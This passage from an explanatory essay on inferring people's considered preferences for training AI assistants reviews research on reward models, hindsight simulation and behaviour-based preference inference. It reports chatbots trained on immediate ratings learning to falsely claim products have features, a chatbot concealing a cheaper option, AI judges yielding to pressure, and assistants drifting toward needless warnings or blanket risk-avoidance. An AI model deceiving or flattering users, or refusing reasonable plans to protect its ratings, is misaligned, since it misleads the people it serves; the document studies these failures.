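It does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference. Asking for an explanation may also create a preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between two faces and were then shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Those who accepted the swap carried the false preference into later choices. In other experiments, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. This is another reason to hide founders' earlier choices from them, and it makes it safer for a developer to ask for reasons only after the founder has chosen again. A reason is more informative if it fits only one of the reviews. "It noticed that my price is double everyone else's" fits only the frank review, while "clear and useful" could describe either.

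Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models, several of them now superseded, choose between answers and give reasons, then calmly told them they had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some models that caught the error seemed to be merely rereading their own text. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still corrected nearly every error. Pressure was far more effective than false information, with the typical model switching 91% of the time when Wu described its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider. An AI judge that changes its verdict when asked to think again may therefore only be yielding to the pressure.

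### Near-ties and hidden differences

People are probably least consistent about close comparisons, and errors there can do the most damage. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might not notice. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

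The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left much of the signal intact, while reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. The second result is a worst case, since real raters wouldn't get every close comparison wrong. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected when labels carry no information, yet the reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

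A comparison can look close for two reasons, which Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates with a small change to the usual formula:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × difference

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The difference is how much better A would seem to someone who had considered everything relevant. Attention measures how strongly that difference affects the choice, and the default is any bias unrelated to the difference, such as a habit of picking the left-hand answer.

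Suppose there is no default. If two reviews differ by 0.2 points and attention is 1, the log-odds are 0.2 and 55% of founders choose the better review. If the reviews differ by 2 points but attention is only 0.1, because the price problem appears in a footnote on page nine, the log-odds and the percentage are the same. An ordinary reward model treats both as near-ties. Xing proves that a developer can't distinguish the two cases from choices alone, however many they collect. Halving attention also roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which review is better.

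When attention varies between comparisons, the fitted scores can even contradict the majority. In an example adapted from Xing's, review A is best, B is second and C is worst. A wins only 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, because its strengths are easy to miss. B wins 88% of its comparisons with C, because C's faults are obvious beside B. After 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128, so the usual formula ranks B first, even though most choices between the two favored A.

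Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The votes contained more circular patterns than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores could fit them. But the misfit was small, and pooling different people and questions can also produce circular patterns. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06.

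Developers need information besides the choices themselves, and response times are easy to record. In data that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A founder's hesitation is harder to interpret, because a slow choice could mean a near-tie, a difficult review or a phone call.

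A more direct method is to draw raters' attention to what the responses say and ask again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or giving less weight to ratings that fail the time check, but a hidden difference can also make ratings fail it, so a developer who discarded all unstable comparisons would lose some of those in which reflection could help most. Suppose founders split evenly over two reviews and often contradict themselves. The developer can point out the main claims of both reviews, including the one about prices, and then collect two more judgments from each founder a few days apart. If most founders now choose the frank review both times, the difference was probably hidden. If they still contradict themselves, the reviews may be equally good for them, or they may not care, and the developer has no reliable preference to train on. If half choose the frank review both times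 and half choose the flattering one both times, the founders have settled preferences and disagree with each other.

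## Asking people after the consequences are known

A founder can't tell whether a business will make money by reading two reviews of it, however carefully. When the founder gives the flattering review a thumbs-up, the rating partly reflects how pleasant the review was to read and partly how useful the founder expects it to be. That expectation depends on what the assistant has just told the founder.

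A model that learns from such ratings can raise its score by giving advice that works out better or by making people expect more from the same advice. The second is often easier. For example, a model can write in one sentence that customers will happily pay double, but developing a product they would pay that much for takes months.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed instead collecting hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing the consequences of an interaction. Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them. The paper appeared in *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026.

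### Foresight value and hindsight value

After a conversation, the user acts and the world responds. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of what the user gets out of the following N steps:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Each r is the reward at one step, which depends on the state of the world, the user's action and the user's preferences. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

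Let s be the state of the world, such as what competitors charge, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility that a user in state of mind z can expect if the world is in state s. The two values are averages of this same quantity over different beliefs about the world:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

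Here b(s | z) is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and P(s | w) is what a simulator predicts from its own information, w. Both values depend on z through what the user does, but only the foresight value also depends on it through what the user expects to happen. Under the hindsight value, the assistant can still influence whether the founder launches the business, as any adviser would, but it gains nothing by making the launch look better than the simulator predicts.

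### How wrong the simulation can be

Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. Buying a set is worth 1 if it has 8K and -1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. One set has a 10% chance of having 8K. If the shop's chatbot admits this, the buyer leaves and the utility is 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the buyer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value of the claim is 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90, so training on immediate ratings favours the claim. Its hindsight value depends on the simulator:

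| Simulator | Chance of 8K it predicts | Hindsight value of the claim | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | -0.80 | Honest |
| Too optimistic | 40% | -0.20 | Honest |
| Far too optimistic | 60% | 0.20 | The claim |
| Believes the chatbot | 95% | 0.90 | The claim |

The second row shows why an imperfect simulation can still help. The simulator is wrong by 30 percentage points, but the chatbot can't increase that error by talking, and the honest answer still scores higher. The simulator can still be wrong even though the conversation doesn't affect it. In the third row, it overrates the set, so the chatbot learns to sell it. With thousands of products, training could teach the chatbot to steer buyers towards whichever ones the simulator overrates.

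In the last row, the simulator's prompt included the conversation and its prediction relied on the chatbot's claim, so the hindsight value is no better than the foresight value. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. That is easy for a television purchase, because the prompt only needs to include which television the buyer chose. For a business launch, it needs to include the founder's prices and sales targets, and the founder may have copied those from the chatbot along with the reasons for them. A developer can check for this leak by changing what the chatbot said, keeping the founder's decisions fixed, and seeing whether the predicted sales change.

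The theory also allows the assistant's own model to act as the simulator. This satisfies the condition if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, but the assistant and simulator may share mistakes. If the model overestimates competitors' prices by a factor of two, it could recommend a high price in its review and then simulate excellent sales, so the advice would be rated well in hindsight despite the error.

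Two other problems would remain even with a perfect simulator. The person giving the hindsight rating has usually read the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming excuse could still earn a better rating. The first version of *RLHS* also assumes that the assistant's output doesn't change how the world responds to an action. An assistant that advises thousands of founders to enter the same market would break that assumption.

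### Training a shop's chatbot

The main experiment used a simulated shop. In each case a buyer considered three products of one type, such as televisions or laptops, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see everything, but the buyer couldn't see the features and sometimes couldn't see the prices either. Training took five steps.

1. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a buyer who required one feature and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The buyer visited two shops and talked to each one's chatbot.
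2. The buyer thought over what the chatbot had said, then chose a product or bought nothing.
3. The simulator, also Llama-3.1-70B, revealed the outcome. With "partial hindsight", the buyer got limited information, such as whether the purchase had the required feature. With "oracle hindsight", the buyer got all of it. Ordinary training skipped this step.
4. The buyer said which shop had given better service.
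5. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train a smaller model as the chatbot.

They tried two main training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) carries out the usual last step of RLHF, using a reward model's scores to make small changes to the chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model.

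The researchers set a buyer's utility at 0 if they bought nothing, -1 if their purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With ordinary PPO training, simulated buyers mostly gave the chatbot the top rating, but their average utility was -0.71. With partial hindsight, ratings stayed high and average utility rose to 0.18. Ordinary training was more harmful with PPO than with DPO. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the shop with restaurant recommendations or advice on online courses.

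A later paper examined how the ordinarily trained chatbots had earned their ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, recorded how often one of them told a buyer that the cheapest product had the desired feature:

| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
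| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases were equally common, the chatbot's information would have supported 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers to estimate what it treated as true. Training mainly weakened the link between those estimates and what the model told buyers, rather than making the estimates less accurate. This is what one would expect if training rewards overly optimistic forecasts.

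### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the chatbot on 200 people. Both were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, one using immediate ratings and the other using partial hindsight. Each participant was told which feature their product had to have, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their product had the feature, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

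| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the chatbots by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, and might have kept the worse one. Higher immediate ratings were associated with higher utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but ratings and utility had no significant relationship among people who used the other one.

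The study also partly provides the comparison that Gebreegziabher and colleagues lacked. Both groups rated their chatbot twice, but only the ordinarily trained chatbot's ratings fell, so rating a chatbot a second time probably didn't cause the drop.

The study had 200 participants, but they shared ten shopping scenarios and received replies that the researchers had generated in advance, so the results depend on a small set of conversations. The hindsight-trained chatbot did better in most of the ten scenarios. Participants did not spend their own money or have to live with a bad purchase, and the session took about five minutes.

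### Simulated judges and stated requirements

People evaluated the finished chatbots, but AI judges supplied all the training labels. To check the judge, the researchers had 30 people compare the shops in each of ten scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. The perfect agreement isn't decisive, because a judge that agreed with the majority only 70% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 3% of the time.

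Individual people are harder to predict than majorities. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini played individual buyers in another experiment and predicted their responses with 61.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was above 50% for 79.2% of the buyers. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may do better. The chatbots in the shopping study were also small, with seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the study doesn't show how well the method works on today's leading assistants.

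A more basic limit is that the researchers fixed utility in advance, based on the required feature and the price. A buyer who asked for 8K and received 4K had a false belief about the product, and the outcome corrected it. No buyer found out after a month that picture quality mattered less to them than they had thought. The experiment therefore tests whether hindsight corrects factual mistakes, but provides little evidence about changes in what people value. A separate problem is that some outcomes change the standards people use to judge them.

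### Honesty outside the shop

What the chatbots learned from shopping carried over to other questions. Liang and colleagues tested chatbots trained only on shopping with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Training with hindsight improved accuracy over the original model, while training on immediate ratings reduced it. The pattern also appeared on TrustLLM, which the researchers used to test for invented facts, sycophancy and poor handling of private information.

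These tests have nothing to do with televisions, so the chatbots probably learned something more general about whether to report what their information supports. The harm from training on immediate ratings also carried over to these tests. A developer who trains an assistant on users' approval in one product should check its honesty elsewhere. But the benchmarks have fixed answers, so they don't test whether the assistant gives personal advice that users would later endorse.

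### Two meanings of regret

One of the hindsight-trained chatbots misled a buyer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot said that only A met the requirement. The buyer bought A, which did have adjustable racks.

With partial hindsight, the buyer would see nothing wrong with this purchase and feel no regret, despite having paid $180 too much and getting a utility of 0.81 when 1 was available. Training on felt regret can therefore reward an assistant for hiding better alternatives, as long as its recommendation is good enough that the buyer doesn't regret it. With oracle hindsight, the buyer would see the cheaper dishwasher, but in practice someone has to find it first.

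Researchers also use "regret" for the gap itself, whatever the person feels. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, define the regret of a step roughly as follows:

regret = value of proceeding as well as possible - expected value after the step actually taken

Kim and colleagues argue that people often judge a choice by comparing it with what else might have happened, so a preference for one answer over another may reflect lower regret in this sense rather than higher reward. Their training method, based on this idea, improved results on mathematical problems and human preference datasets, but they didn't measure whether anyone felt regret.

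People can also feel regret about a choice that has zero regret in the technical sense. Suppose the founder's plan has a 20% chance of earning $500,000 and an 80% chance of losing $200,000. It loses $60,000 on average, so if money is all that matters, rejecting it is the best choice and has zero technical regret. But if a rival then tries the same plan and earns the $500,000, the founder may feel terrible about having followed the frank review.

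### Luck and hindsight bias

Each founder sees only one outcome. If 100 founders launch that plan after reading flattering reviews, about 20 will make money, and some of those will thank the assistant for encouraging them. One founder's hindsight rating is therefore weak evidence about whether the advice was good. Simulation has an advantage because a developer can run the same launch hundreds of times and average the results.

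With enough founders, luck in real outcomes averages out too, but only if the ratings capture everything that matters. Five-star ratings don't capture the size of a loss. Suppose some advice earns $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $500,000 in the other. If the winners give it five stars and the loser gives it one, its average rating is 4.96, even though it loses $4,010 on average. Founders who go bankrupt may also never return to leave a rating.

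Hindsight ratings can also miss the consequences of rejecting a plan. A founder who gives up a business idea may never learn how it would have done. In the human study, people who bought nothing likewise received no hindsight information. An assistant could avoid many bad ratings by advising against anything risky, because few users would discover what they had missed.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgment of what came before it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, an error now called hindsight bias. A related error, outcome bias, is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people thought better of a doctor's decision to operate if the patient survived, even though the doctor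 had the same information either way.

These biases could lead people to rate good advice too low in hindsight. If a new law ruins a sensible business, the founder may think the assistant should have foreseen it, and training on that complaint would teach the assistant to pad its reviews with warnings about unlikely events. A developer can reduce the problem by showing the founder what the assistant knew at the time and asking for separate ratings of the outcome and the advice. With a simulator, the developer can also show several possible outcomes and how often each occurred.

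### Delay and attribution

Liang and colleagues prove that users' hindsight ratings approach their full utility as they see more of the consequences, provided they correctly judge the rewards they have received so far. This happens more slowly when the future matters more. Suppose each month counts for 10% less than the one before. After six months, up to 53% of the founder's maximum possible gain is still to come, and after two years, up to 8%.

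Waiting longer also worsens the problem Railton noticed, that distant results are hard to trace to one choice. By then the founder has asked the assistant hundreds of other questions. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that training drifts towards immediate approval partly because approval is plentiful while later outcomes are rare and hard to trace to any one reply. Companies that recommend videos or products have a similar problem. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes users' true satisfaction as showing only in sparse, noisy behaviour over days or weeks.

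One solution is to count only the outcomes users attribute to the assistant. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues told their AI labeller to do this when looking for regretted actions. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counted, but "I made a terrible decision last week" did not. This rule avoids blaming the assistant for unrelated misfortunes, but it misses influence that users haven't noticed, including false beliefs they never come to regret.

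*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another approach, for AI agents that take many steps to finish a task. After an attempt succeeds, the language model uses that outcome to estimate which earlier steps contributed. This is more promising for a task on a computer, where the record contains every step, than for a year in the founder's life.

A developer could avoid having to trace each outcome back to the advice by assigning reviews at random. Some founders would get frank reviews and others flattering ones, and the developer would compare how the two groups feel a year later. This would show which kind of review served founders better on average, but not which advice helped any particular founder.

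### Feedback from real consequences

The 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* argued for simply delaying human feedback. Some later work trains on what users do next, but the delay is very short. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. If an assistant writes a paragraph and the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the method adds that reply to the same model's input and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. Training then discourages the words that have become less likely. This corrects answers that users can immediately see are wrong. But a founder who liked a flattering review would send a happy reply, which would teach the assistant nothing about the price.

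Following up with people weeks later is feasible, at least in research. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

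Luettgau and colleagues measured these consequences without training a model on them, and their results suggest that such training would be hard. General well-being depends on so much else that one conversation may barely affect it. Asking about regret is more specific, but differences between assistants can still be very small. The non-significant differences in *Tailored to you* were 0.13 and 0.08 standard deviations. A developer would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13.

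Collecting real delayed reports is practical for comparing two finished versions of an assistant, but not for labelling thousands of separate answers. For now, these reports may be most useful for checking simulators. A developer could simulate what happens to a few hundred founders, wait a year, and compare the simulated ratings with the founders' real ones.

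## Inferring considered preferences from behaviour

Most users will never reconsider a judgment for a researcher or report back after a year, but all of them leave a record of what they click, how far they scroll, what text they copy, when they rephrase a question, and whether they come back the next day. This evidence is plentiful and cheap to collect, so developers would like to use it to infer what people would prefer on reflection.

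### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner can't resist Doritos, and had coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders larger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner bought it so that it would learn their preferences.

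In an inversion problem, designers care about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's opinion, but have data only on behaviour. They must infer the mental state from the behaviour, as a submarine's crew infers distances from the time that sound takes to return. Sonar works because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, and collecting more echoes wouldn't replace that knowledge. Similarly, collecting more data on clicks mainly helps designers predict clicks rather than infer the preferences behind them.

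Fatigue causes the same problem as temptation. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm that learns from their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made while tired, and its designers usually don't record how long each doctor had been working. A reward model that predicts thumbs-up ratings has the same weakness.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. People may click on an article without thinking, but reading it to the end takes more of a decision. If one kind of article is often clicked but rarely finished, the clicks probably overstate how much people want it. Giving more weight to the deliberate behaviour reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because even the most deliberate behaviour in the data may be partly automatic. To correct the remaining error, designers need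 a psychological theory of how much the bias would shrink with more thought, or a small survey that asks people directly.

A partial solution can still be useful. People tend to click on the first search results even when a lower one is better. Researchers measured this habit with eye tracking, and search engineers now correct for it when they learn from clicks.

### Longer sessions, less benefit

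Three of the same researchers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, had earlier modelled this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user watches a series of items, such as short videos, and has two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2 that plans ahead.

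The model has four quantities:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the same time.

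A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to continue. This phase lasts 1/(1 - q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v - W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This phase lasts p/(1 - p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases together gives:

expected welfare = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

expected session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

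System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all. It anticipates the second phase, so the user visits only if the expected welfare isn't negative:

(v - W)/(1 - q) ≥ pW/(1 - p)

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. System 2 wants five items on average and gains 5 from them. The platform then makes its videos harder to stop watching, which raises p and changes nothing else:

| p | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
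|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | The user stays away | None | 0 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while the user's benefit falls to zero. Any further increase in p makes the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare.

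Longer sessions can also come with higher welfare. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session again grows from five items to ten, but welfare doubles from 5 to 10. Even the full distribution of session lengths may not reveal which change has happened. Swapping p and q in the fourth row of the table would leave the probability of every session length unchanged but raise welfare from 0 to 2.

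Sessions can become longer and less useful even when the user is not impulsive. If q rises to 0.9 while v falls to 1.3, the user watches ten items instead of five and gains 3 instead of 5. This might happen if a platform replaced one short instructional video with a long series.

A platform can learn more by changing something and watching how users respond. In the model, a reminder to take a break gives control back to system 2. If a surprise reminder came just before a randomly chosen item, half of the users would leave in the ten-item case where p is five sixths, and none would leave in the one where p is 0 and q is 0.9. The platform can also count its users. As p rises, those with better things to do stop visiting first, so longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign. But these tests rely on the designer's assumptions about what a break does and why people leave.

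Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, so system 1's enjoyment doesn't count towards welfare. If each extra video gave pleasure worth 1, and that pleasure counted, welfare would stay at 5 for as long as the user kept visiting. Some people are happy to spend an evening watching silly videos, just as some founders see nothing wrong with enjoying praise. These viewers could have the same session lengths as people who hate spending an evening that way.

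### Why behaviour alone can't reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is completely general. They describe a person by two unknowns. One is a reward function, which specifies what the person wants. The other is a planner, which covers all the skills, habits and errors that turn those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. If a founder always chooses the flattering review, for example, all of these explanations fit:

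| What the founder wants | How the founder chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Picks what they want |
| Frankness | Wants frankness but gives in to praise |
| To avoid flattery above all | Always picks what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Would pick flattery whatever they wanted |

The proof pairs any set of wants with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of what the person wants, so every such pair fits the behaviour perfectly. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

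When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which all the wants are reversed and the planner reverses them back. The explanations in the first, third and fourth rows of the table are all among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

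They also argue, but don't prove, that an explanation most people would find sensible is more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

In practice, we all reject the third row because we assume that people aren't perfectly perverse, but we couldn't have learned that from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. The difficult choice is usually between the first two rows, and assuming that people roughly pursue what they want doesn't settle it.

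Asking the founder to reflect doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer is also behaviour. A developer who trusts the answer assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they have more time and information. That is much more plausible than assuming perfect perversity, but cases such as Huck's show that it is sometimes wrong.

### Assuming that people make particular mistakes

Researchers can make progress by specifying which mistakes they expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to immediate rewards. In a simple version, the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + d). Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days,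 and will change their mind on the thirtieth day.

Evans and colleagues imagined people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An algorithm that allows for temptation can treat Beth's detour as strong evidence that she wants the café, whereas one that assumes people make only random errors would treat it as a mistake.

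In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. An algorithm that assumes people make only random errors infers that they prefer doughnuts. The algorithm that allows for temptation gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% of the answers favoured the café, with a margin of error of seven points.

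These results show that an assumption about mistakes can reverse a conclusion, but not whether the new conclusion is right, because the walkers were fictional and the researchers could compare the algorithm's inferences only with other people's guesses. The detour was also ambiguous. When there was a closed noodle shop on the long route, some people suggested that the walker had been heading there and didn't know it was closed. An observer likewise has to decide whether a founder who keeps choosing flattering reviews is giving in to temptation or has a false belief about prices.

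Other assumptions help an observer infer other preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions that people make without knowing all the facts. Suppose a founder postpones a launch whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 10%. If the founder is weighing the risks correctly, missing a fault must seem nine times as bad to them as a needless delay. Their decisions wouldn't have revealed this ratio if they had always known whether there was a fault. The paper proves that such trade-offs are easier to learn when decisions are more uncertain, and that under some conditions an observer can learn them exactly even from people who decide imperfectly.

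### Learning from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring people's considered preferences from when they come back, rather than from what they do during a visit. They assumed that a tempting session creates a strong urge to return that fades quickly, while a useful session creates a weaker urge that lasts longer.

In their model, each past visit adds two boosts to the rate at which a user returns:

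rate of visits = usual rate + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(-b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(-b₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit. a₁ and a₂ are the expected numbers of extra visits that the past visit directly triggers through temptation and through usefulness, and they depend on what the user saw. b₁ and b₂ determine how quickly the two boosts fade. In the main experiments, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the first boost has fallen to about 2% of its starting level and the second to 37%.

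Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under three main conditions, a platform with enough data can learn both boosts, and therefore which content the user finds useful. The boosts must fade at different speeds, the platform must have shown the user a wide enough variety of content, and what it shows must not depend on when the user previously visited. The last condition is hard to meet because recommendation systems normally adjust to a user's recent visits.

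They tested the method only on artificial data generated from their own model. The method recovered the simulated user's preferences well when b₁ and b₂ were far apart, and badly when they were equal. Recommending the content it identified as useful achieved the highest possible usefulness. Recommending content by a mixture of temptation and usefulness, which stood in for engagement, achieved little more than half that when temptation and usefulness conflicted even slightly.

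One of these experiments used about a million sessions for a single user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. Fewer sessions might be enough. The researchers also suggest combining data from similar users, but this would make individual preferences harder to see.

The mathematics separates a fast boost from a slow one, but the researchers assume that the slow one measures usefulness. That assumption would be wrong for someone with a lasting compulsion, and the researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addiction. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that by making its content so tempting that people never stay away for long.

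### What Twitter users said about their feeds

There is good evidence from real feeds that behaviour and stated preferences differ. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent reading.

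A browser extension hid the feed while it collected the tweets. The users then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They also rated the emotions in the tweets and their own reactions. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the algorithm's tweets scored higher than the most recent ones:

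| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see more like it | 0.06 | -0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (-0.17). Earlier experiments inside Twitter found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they were shown the most recent ones. So if Twitter had judged the political tweets by engagement, it would have concluded that users liked them.

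But the gap was small, and it reversed for tweets overall, where users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Users also answered right after reading each tweet and weren't asked again later, so their judgments were more deliberate than clicks but not necessarily considered.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Even users who choose carefully may prefer to hear mostly from people who agree with them.

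*The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues that found a different pattern for race and religion. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the US or another religion in India, even though users said they valued those posts just as much as others. Facebook's list of suggested friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same bias. Reflection may reduce some preferences for one's own group, such as those based on race, but leave political ones intact.

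One variation of the simulated Twitter feed did better by choosing the less hostile tweets when a user wanted several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But the choice reflects a judgment about what is good for society, and shouldn't count as the user's own preference. The test was also limited, because no one used the feed, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets the feed could show. Milli and colleagues published the study in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025.

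A newer study found a similar mismatch on X (formerly Twitter). According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 users about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found the mismatch particularly among Democrats. It suggests that they reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of the same. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment. If it is right, it complicates the advice to trust more deliberate behaviour, because replying takes more effort than clicking, yet an angry reply doesn't mean the user wants to see more such posts.

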